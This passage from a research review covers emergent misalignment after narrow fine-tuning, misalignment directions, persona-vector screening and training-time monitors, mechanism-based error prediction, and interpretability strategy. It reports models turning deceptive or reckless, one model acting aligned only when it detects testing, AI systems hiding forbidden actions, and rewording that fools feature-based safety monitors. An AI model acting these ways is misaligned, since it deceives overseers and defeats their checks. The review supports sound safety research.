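| abb | 2 | 2 |
| aabbb | 3 | 3 |
| abbbb | 2 | 4 |

Networks that had rarely counted b during pretraining did well only on strings like the first two. They seemed to have kept their ability to count a and added a small correction, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper.

Several methods suggested that fine-tuning with small steps left the original ability in place beneath a wrapper. Removing 5 to 15 neurons after such fine-tuning brought back the ability to count a, while counting b got worse. Probes could still read the number of a's from the networks' internal activity. The researchers also tested a transformer whose weights they had generated from a written program, so they knew its mechanism in advance. After gentle fine-tuning to count b, it still attended to a. Larger training steps could change the original ability more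 deeply, so fine-tuning often produces a wrapper but doesn't always.

If the old ability is intact, it should return quickly under further training. Networks that had often counted *b* in pretraining were counting *a* perfectly again after 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had relied on the shortcut needed about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for networks pretrained to count *b* instead of *a*. That difference is modest, so the pruning result is better evidence for the networks that relied on the shortcut.

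The researchers also tried small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for two ways of suppressing twists and for a control model whose pretraining stories had none:

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
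|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second model had looked just like one that had never learned to write twists, but it relearned them much faster. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories, so small differences mean little.

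Jain and colleagues warn that a developer could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning the model, even on a task that seems unrelated. Their mechanism makes this plausible, but they didn't test it in these experiments, because they revived each ability with data that required that ability.

Their wrappers were in a few neurons, whereas the shift in GPT-2 was spread over many. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO causes the difference because it discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour, which ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't do.

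### Bad advice on one subject, bad conduct on many

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training on one narrow subject can make a model behave badly on others, which they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other things. Presenting the same code as material for a security course largely prevented this. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

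Turner, Soligo and colleagues then produced cleaner examples in smaller models, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. In its simplest form, the add-on computes a single number from the model's activity and adds a fixed pattern scaled by that number, so researchers can follow nearly everything that training changes.

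Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same data. A second model scored the answers to 168 questions on other subjects, using a scale of 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence. Answers counted as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. The rates of misaligned answers were 26.8% after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training.

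Other replications are less consistent. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, trained on the same three subjects with ordinary chat data mixed in. Only one became significantly misaligned, at 18%. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became clearly more misaligned with both random seeds. So narrow training doesn't reliably make a small model misaligned, and the result depends heavily on the subject.

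The measurements are also crude. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single misalignment rate can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in conduct, and it can be low even when one behaviour has changed a lot. Deception increased most consistently across the models tested, but each combination of model and data had only one training run.

### Does the change come suddenly?

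Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition during training, both in the add-on and in the model's behaviour. To detect turns in the path of the add-on's weights, they measured the cosine of the angle between the direction back to the weights shortly before a given step and the direction forward to the weights shortly after it. On a straight path these directions are opposite, so the cosine is −1. It is 0 for a right-angled turn and +1 for a complete reversal, so a spike towards +1 marks a change in the direction of training. If such a spike reliably came before misalignment, developers could use it as a warning.

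In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this in a 14-billion-parameter model by training it alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model became misaligned, but the spike was not a dependable sign of it. A spike appeared around step 200 of the first round, but it did not line up with the misalignment scores or recur in later rounds. The comparison is not ideal, since the spike came from a single add-on and the scores they cite came from a model with add-ons throughout.

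The researchers also found that an apparent cure was an artefact of answer length. After training on 40 examples of safe advice, the model seemed cured and resisted further bad training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

Schreiber and Goldstein give developers a more practical reason to watch the timing of misalignment. In the runs that became misaligned, the last saved version before misalignment had learned 93% of the coding task on average. In five of seven such runs, stopping early would have avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task. However, this gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned may be specific to some kinds of data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) mostly studied models with 32 billion parameters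 and found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell. When they varied the learning schedule for financial advice, they didn't find a version that had learned the advice equally well and behaved much better elsewhere.

### A direction that different models share

Researchers can estimate a direction for misalignment by averaging a model's internal activity over misaligned answers and subtracting the average over aligned ones:

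direction = average activity (misaligned) − average activity (aligned)

In a second paper from 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that models trained on different subjects ended up with nearly the same direction. They could also suppress misalignment in one model with a direction from another.

Haseeb and Tahir asked which components produce this direction. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from each misaligned model into the original model, and measured how far this moved the activity along the direction. Of 368 heads, three were among the top five for all three subjects. With random lists, the chance of even one shared head would be below 1 in 1,000. The researchers then gave each misaligned model the original model's outputs for its top five heads, and compared the result with random sets of heads from the same layers:

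| Misaligned answers to nine questions | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads restored | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, but the medical model kept more than half of its misalignment without them. The test was also small, with only nine questions. The example answers that defined the directions all came from the medical model, so the directions may fit that model better than the others.

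The direction may exist before any bad training. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model process the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected only the description of the speaker. Nadaf summarised this difference in four directions for each of four subjects. The directions for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

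Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random ones had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning. These results are strong evidence that the directions cause misaligned answers. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so as a remedy it is close to not fine-tuning the model at all. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested a gentler method, which steers a model along such directions during training. The model stayed coherent, but the method only partly suppressed the unwanted trait and sometimes changed how the model refused requests.

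### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Learning to give bad advice about everything is simpler than learning to give it only about medicine, because the model doesn't also have to recognise when the subject is medicine. If a general direction for recklessness already exists, a small push along it is enough to produce bad advice on any subject. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) makes this argument for insecure code, and adds that the ability to misbehave must already be in the weights and the push only makes it accessible. Lee and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, except that fine-tuning had pushed their model away from bad conduct.

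Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues supported this idea in 2026 by comparing broad and narrow solutions and finding that the broad one was more efficient and more stable. Efficiency also explains why weight decay favours the circuit that generalises correctly in modular addition, but here the solution that generalises more widely is the harmful one.

This account predicts that bad data spread over several subjects should do more broad damage than the same amount on one, because recognising each subject separately becomes harder. Nadaf divided a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects and found this effect. But the account does not predict how much bad data a given model can tolerate, or explain why Schreiber and Goldstein saw so little misalignment in small models.

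### Scoring the training data in advance

The most direct attempt at early warning is *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues. A persona vector is a direction for one trait, such as evil or sycophancy. To find it, the researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and take the difference in activity. They can then score any text by how far it moves the model's activity along the vector:

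score = activity × vector, multiplied entry by entry and added up

Suppose the activity has only two numbers and the vector is (0.6, 0.8). An answer that produces the activity (1, 2) scores 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, while a harmless answer to the same question, with activity (1, 1), scores 1.4. The difference of 0.8 suggests that training on the first answer would push the model towards the trait. A developer can average such differences over a whole dataset before training.

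*Persona Vectors* reported a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's vector and how much of that trait the model then showed. That helps in checking a trained model, but a warning before training also requires the data's score to predict the movement. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested this on data with no harmful content. They fine-tuned a model with 27 billion parameters on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, in five grades of wrongness. When the training errors were in mathematics, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst.

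The persona scores also rose with the grade of wrongness, especially those for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, so on this test they would have ranked the datasets correctly. But another language model had assigned these grades just by reading the answers, so judging the text would have given the same ranking.

In a second test, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues made two datasets for each of 12 facts, both teaching the same falsehood. They produced one by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other described a world in which the falsehood was true. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

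Neither kind of screening could have predicted this:

- **Judging the text:** A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, and a language model scoring harm flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.
- **Persona vectors:** Both false datasets scored higher than matching true ones for dishonesty, manipulativeness and hallucination, but they scored about the same as each other.

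The vectors therefore detected the falsehood, which the text filters missed, but did not predict how much damage it would do. A measurement taken after training, too late to prevent the damage, tracked it much more closely. The researchers used a probe on the model's internal activity to compare how true the real fact and the taught falsehood appeared. In models trained on the first kind of dataset, the more the real fact still scored above the falsehood, the more misaligned the model was, with a correlation of 0.96.

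### Warnings during training

Developers can also measure a model's activity during training. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a monitor for each model on four sets of training data and tested it on three others. Of 468 saved versions, 217 gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time.

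| Monitor | Misaligned versions missed | False alarms among the other 251 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 4 | 5 |
| Persona vector for evil | 8 | 64 |
| Training loss | 102 | 40 |

A monitor using a single persona vector was sensitive but raised many false alarms, while one using seven directions together was accurate. Directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality did far worse.

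However, the seven-trait monitor mostly detects misalignment rather than predicting it. In 24 runs that went wrong, its first alarm came before the model crossed the 6% line in four, at the same saved version in 16 and afterwards in four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a low-effort way to decide when to run fuller tests. It may also need recalibration for a new model. Applied unchanged to two models with 14 billion parameters, it worked well on Phi-4 but missed every misaligned version of Qwen 2.5. After recalibration on Qwen 2.5, it missed 16.4% of them.

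Some measurements taken before training or at its start predict which questions a model will later answer badly. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activity on a question before fine-tuning accounted for 20–50% of the variation in how harmless its later answers were. Nadaf calculated how the first training step on insecure code would shift a model's preference for misaligned answers to each question. These calculated shifts had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the actual shifts over the next 375 steps.

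A developer could not use either result to judge whether a dataset is safe. In Nadaf's test, the first training step on harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than the first step on insecure code did. The forecast mainly identified questions on which the model's answers shifted easily, whatever the training data.

### Reading the data instead

A careful reader might do better than the simple text filters. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict if a given dataset would make a given model noticeably worse in one of 16 ways, such as deception or sycophancy. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a case that went wrong above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The leading models scored only 0.48 to 0.65 when prompted directly.

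The researchers then divided the task between two models and a formula. One AI agent searched the dataset and reported any corrupting patterns, and a second model rated how consistently these patterns pushed towards each kind of failure. A simple formula combined four numbers: the rating for the failure in question, the highest rating for any failure, how often the failure had occurred in other training runs, and how often the untrained model already showed it. This method scored 0.80 on new datasets and on stronger models than those used to fit the formula. Most of the information came from how strongly the data pushed towards misbehaviour of any kind, which fits the finding that narrow training tends to produce a broad change.

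This forecast did not need the model's internal activity. It is hard to compare with the persona-vector results because Chen and colleagues used different data and measured conduct with multiple-choice questions. They also filtered UltraChat, a real training dataset of conversations, by removing the examples that their method flagged. Models trained on the remaining examples usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but an audit of their behaviour in open conversation found little advantage.

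## Whether these predictions work in larger models

Most of the mechanisms described so far come from networks small enough to examine part by part. Nobody has fully explained how a general language model with billions of parameters works, so researchers have tested whether a partial explanation is enough to predict such a model's mistakes.

### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They tried to predict whether the model's answer to an unfamiliar question was right without checking it against the correct answer. They reasoned that if the model normally solves a task by working out an intermediate fact, an answer it reaches without that fact is more likely to be wrong.

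Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in a sentence. The intermediate fact in this task is whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues searched the model's internal activity for directions that carry this fact, so that copying the values along these directions from one sentence to another changes the answer as expected.

Counterfactual simulation is a form of patching. Suppose the model answers an unfamiliar sentence with the second name. The researchers copy the position value from that run into runs on ordinary sentences that the model gets right. If the value means what it usually does, the model should choose the second name in those sentences too. The less often the model does so, the more likely its original answer was wrong.

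Value probing needs fewer runs of the model. It trains a simple classifier on familiar sentences that the model gets right, teaching it to read the position value, and uses the classifier's confidence as the prediction. Low confidence means the value lies between the two usual groups or far from both, which suggests the model hasn't computed the position correctly.

The researchers also tested the model on judging whether a price falls within a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following an instruction related to Harry Potter. For each task, they made two changes that left the right method the same but lowered the model's accuracy, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs. They compared their methods with the probability the model gave its own answer, and with an ordinary probe trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The table gives the chance that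 each method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, for four of the ten changes:

| Task and change | Model's own probability | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Prices, in another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Facts, with different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

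Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Value probing was usually worse. Knowing the mechanism mattered less on familiar inputs, where the ordinary probe beat counterfactual simulation on prices by 0.955 to 0.907. But a probe can rely on anything that accompanies right answers in its training examples. When the researchers rephrased the sentences in the name task, the ordinary probe's score fell from 0.82 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

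These are good results for partial explanations. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers knew little more than how the model handles the format, and the method still helped on unfamiliar inputs. However, someone has to propose the intermediate fact first. Some activity in early layers also strongly affected the answer but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes it equally well whether or not it answers correctly. Because the method needs both the question and the model's answer, it can flag a likely mistake but can't predict which kinds of question will cause one.

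Features that people can read do not automatically have the same advantage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team predicted that a probe built on sparse autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary probe, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was mostly false.

Sparse autoencoders may still help detect unusual inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that typos and jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training, activate more features, including spurious ones, than ordinary text does. The researchers used this effect to measure how unfamiliar a prompt is and to fine-tune models to be more robust. But a model can answer an unfamiliar prompt correctly, and the measure doesn't show what a wrong answer would be.

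### Misleading a model that counts characters

A more specific prediction came from a study of line breaks. In text with a fixed width, every line ends before a certain number of characters. A language model continuing such text has to keep to this limit, although it receives tokens rather than characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this:

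1. Attention heads in the early layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The model represents the total as a point on a curve that winds through a few dimensions of its internal activity. Different features are active along different stretches of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain fire at different locations.
2. The model represents the usual line width on a similar curve. Further attention heads twist one curve relative to the other so that they respond when the count is slightly below the width. This gives an estimate of how many characters remain.
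3. Later layers compare the space remaining with the length of the next word. The model stores these two estimates at right angles to each other, so a straight boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

If lines are 50 characters wide and the current one has 44, six characters are left. The word "iron" fits with the space before it, but "aluminium" doesn't, so the model should start a new line before "aluminium".

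A simplified version of step 2 resembles the clock method for modular addition. If counts and widths were points on one circle, a head could compute

attention score = cos(s × (width − count − 5))

where s sets how far each character moves the point. The score is highest when five characters remain. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but comparing positions by rotation works similarly.

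The count depends on finding the previous line break. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the attention heads that find it also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to computer code, so they inserted "@@" into ordinary prose. This drew attention away from the real line break and made the model less likely to start a new line where it should have. They compare such strings to visual illusions. Other strings, many of them symbols used in code, also disrupted the count, but most had much less effect.

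This is one of the best predictions made from a mechanism in a large model, because hardly anyone testing line breaks would think to add "@@" to a paragraph of prose. A program that tried every pair of symbols could also have found the effect, but only if someone had chosen to test line breaks this way. The damage is minor, and the explanation covers only one narrow skill.

### Two routes to a sum

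*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) had traced how the same model adds 36 and 59. The model uses two routes in parallel. One estimates the total roughly, while the other uses something like a memorised table to work out that 6 + 9 ends in 5. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, only 95 has the right last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the usual school method of carrying a 1, so researchers could not rely on its account instead of examining the mechanism.

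If the model's two routes produce the right last digit but a rough estimate that is too far off, the answer should be wrong by a multiple of 10, such as 85 or 105 instead of 95. The three-column network would make different errors, because it loses carries when columns add up to 9. But the researchers were explaining a correct answer and didn't test whether the model's wrong answers follow this pattern.

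Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed a way to look for a model's weaknesses without working out what its circuits do. If a model has learned a general method, it should use much the same circuit for every version of a task. Sun tested this on addition in Gemma-2-2b, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. The first and second numbers each had one to eight digits, and each of the 64 combinations of lengths was a separate subtask.

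For each subtask, Sun scored all of the model's more than 79,000 connections:

importance of a connection = average error without it − average error with it

The similarity of two circuits is the correlation between their rankings of the connections, so 1 means that both rank them in the same order. With a similarity threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families. Sums with the longer number first fell into a different family from sums with the longer number second. Sun reasoned that a model that had fully learned addition would treat these alike, since the order doesn't affect the total. Because this model didn't, Sun expected its accuracy to differ between them. Swapping the numbers changed accuracy by more than 20% in some cases, and the model usually did better when the longer number came first.

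The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 all the subtasks fell into one family, so they share some important components, while at a threshold close to 1 nearly every subtask had its own family. Swapping two numbers is also very easy to test directly. A stable circuit can still be consistently wrong. The one-layer network that Quirke and Barez studied apparently used its three-column method whether or not a sum had a long carry, so a consistency check could easily have missed the fault.

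### Obstacles that grow with size

The counting mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku accounts for only a tiny part of what the model does, and tracing such mechanisms takes a lot of work. In the study that examined the model's addition, the researchers reported satisfying insight from their tracing method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Automatic labels speed up the work, but they usually describe when a feature is active, which may not reveal what it does. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated parts of the line-break study in openly available models and found that the automatic labels often missed the features' role in counting. It also found that a model's size alone did not determine how well it handled line breaks, so a mechanism found in one model can't be assumed to exist in another of similar size. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports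 preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of a model help predict whether changing that feature will steer the model's behaviour. Labels could take these connections into account.

Several mechanisms can also contribute to one answer. If only one of the two routes for addition fails, predicting the answer requires knowing how the model will combine that route's output with the other's. Backup components, like those in GPT-2 small's name circuit, make such predictions even harder.

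An explanation also depends on the text researchers used to find it. Someone who had studied line breaks only in ordinary prose could describe the counting heads accurately without learning that they attend to "@@". This is a serious problem for predicting failures, because the inputs most likely to cause them are often missing from the original examples.

### How closely a replacement matches the model

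Many explanations of large models describe a replacement network rather than the model itself. Two common replacements are sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and is trained to reproduce the layer's output using only a few active features. A prediction of failure based on such features may be wrong if the replacement stops matching the model on unusual inputs.

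In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how much these features change when someone rewords a sentence. They compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording in five small open models. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym left only about 8 or 9 of the 20 unchanged in the worst layer. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, about 2 remained. GPT-2's transcoder was more stable, with 16 or 17 remaining after one synonym and about 11 after full rephrasing.

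This could mislead a safety monitor. In the paper's main example, a request to grow a dangerous pathogen activates features related to cultivating one. After a small change in wording, the most active features relate to workplace culture, so a monitor relying on them would let the request through.

Ladner and Althoff then used formal verification to limit how far a replacement can differ from the part it replaces. They call a transcoder δ-equivalent to an MLP layer if

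largest difference between any number in the layer's output and the matching number in the transcoder's output ≤ δ

for every internal state in a chosen set. Suppose the layer outputs (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and the transcoder outputs (1.7, −0.9, 0.5). The largest difference is 0.3. If no other state in the set produces a larger difference, the transcoder is 0.3-equivalent to the layer. For a sparse autoencoder, the comparison is between the activity it receives and its reconstruction of that activity.

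A verification program proves an upper limit on the difference between the two networks by calculating what both could do across the whole set of states. A separate search for bad cases gives a lower limit, and the true maximum lies between the two. The upper limit also covers states that nobody has tried, which testing a thousand paraphrases would not do.

The guarantee depends on the choice of set. Ideally, the set would contain every state that replacing words with synonyms could produce, but current programs can't follow such a large set through a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff therefore build a separate set for each layer from the states that altered inputs produce there and all weighted averages of those states. The guarantee doesn't apply to a paraphrase that produces a state outside this set. It also covers only one layer at a time, and the definition doesn't specify how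 small δ must be for a replacement to count as faithful.

For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the proven limit in layer 1 was below 1. Both the upper and lower limits rose in later layers, so a weakness in the verification program doesn't fully explain the increase. Ladner and Althoff argue that the replacements in later layers may be too inaccurate to interpret meaningfully.

Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with verification in mind lowered the proven limit by about 90% and reduced the average number of active features to 13.9. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to remain active. Some of this instability may accurately reflect GPT-2, which changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym.

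The paper provides a way to measure one source of error and shows that training can reduce it. Despite its title, it doesn't prove that interpreting large models is impossible. But even a very small δ would not be enough to predict what the model will answer, because that also requires knowing how the layers interact and interpreting the features correctly.

### Whether to aim for full understanding

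The failed prediction about sparse autoencoder probes contributed to a change of direction by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity, without knowing how accurate they needed to be. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved away from complete reverse-engineering, which still seemed "far out of reach". The team would instead work directly on safety problems and check its progress on tasks with measurable results.

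The DeepMind team's main example concerned Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted an internal direction associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They corrected a misleading test without knowing the model's full mechanism. The DeepMind team doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with enough time, or argue that everyone should stop trying.

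*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that such tasks reward whatever improves a score, whether or not it increases understanding. Interpretability methods also have to compete with simpler methods that don't require the extra work of examining a model's internals. That competition is fair for someone who wants a better detector today, but it is a poorer test of basic research that might take years to become useful.

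Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced much of the early work on transformer circuits, has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people reading their output may miss problems. Another is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to hide forbidden actions, and developers need to find out why. The team still wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour, as researchers have tried to do on a smaller scale with persona vectors.

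Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text looks more tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which uses two language models. The first turns a model's internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model recognised a test without mentioning it.

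The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to build monitors for its deployed models, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary defence. They can help catch misconduct as it happens, which is a different task from predicting which inputs will cause it.

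ARC still aims for full understanding, but thinks networks with a few hundred parameters, like those in AlgZoo, must become easy to explain first. Until then, a convincing description of a few features in a model with billions of parameters is weak evidence that researchers understand the whole model.

Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire are more optimistic because they think most neurons are already readable. If they are right, researchers could often study the model's own neurons and avoid the mismatch that Ladner and Althoff measured. But testingthewaters argues that descriptions of neurons also have to work on unfamiliar text, because the original case for reverse-engineering included finding dangerous behaviour before it appears in use.

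Potts, who doubted Cammarata's essay and is one of Huang's co-authors, is hopeful about interpretability research overall. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. Researchers can also inspect every weight and repeat an experiment exactly, which biologists can rarely do. These are good reasons to expect progress, but they don't show how much of a large model people will be able to explain, or how soon.
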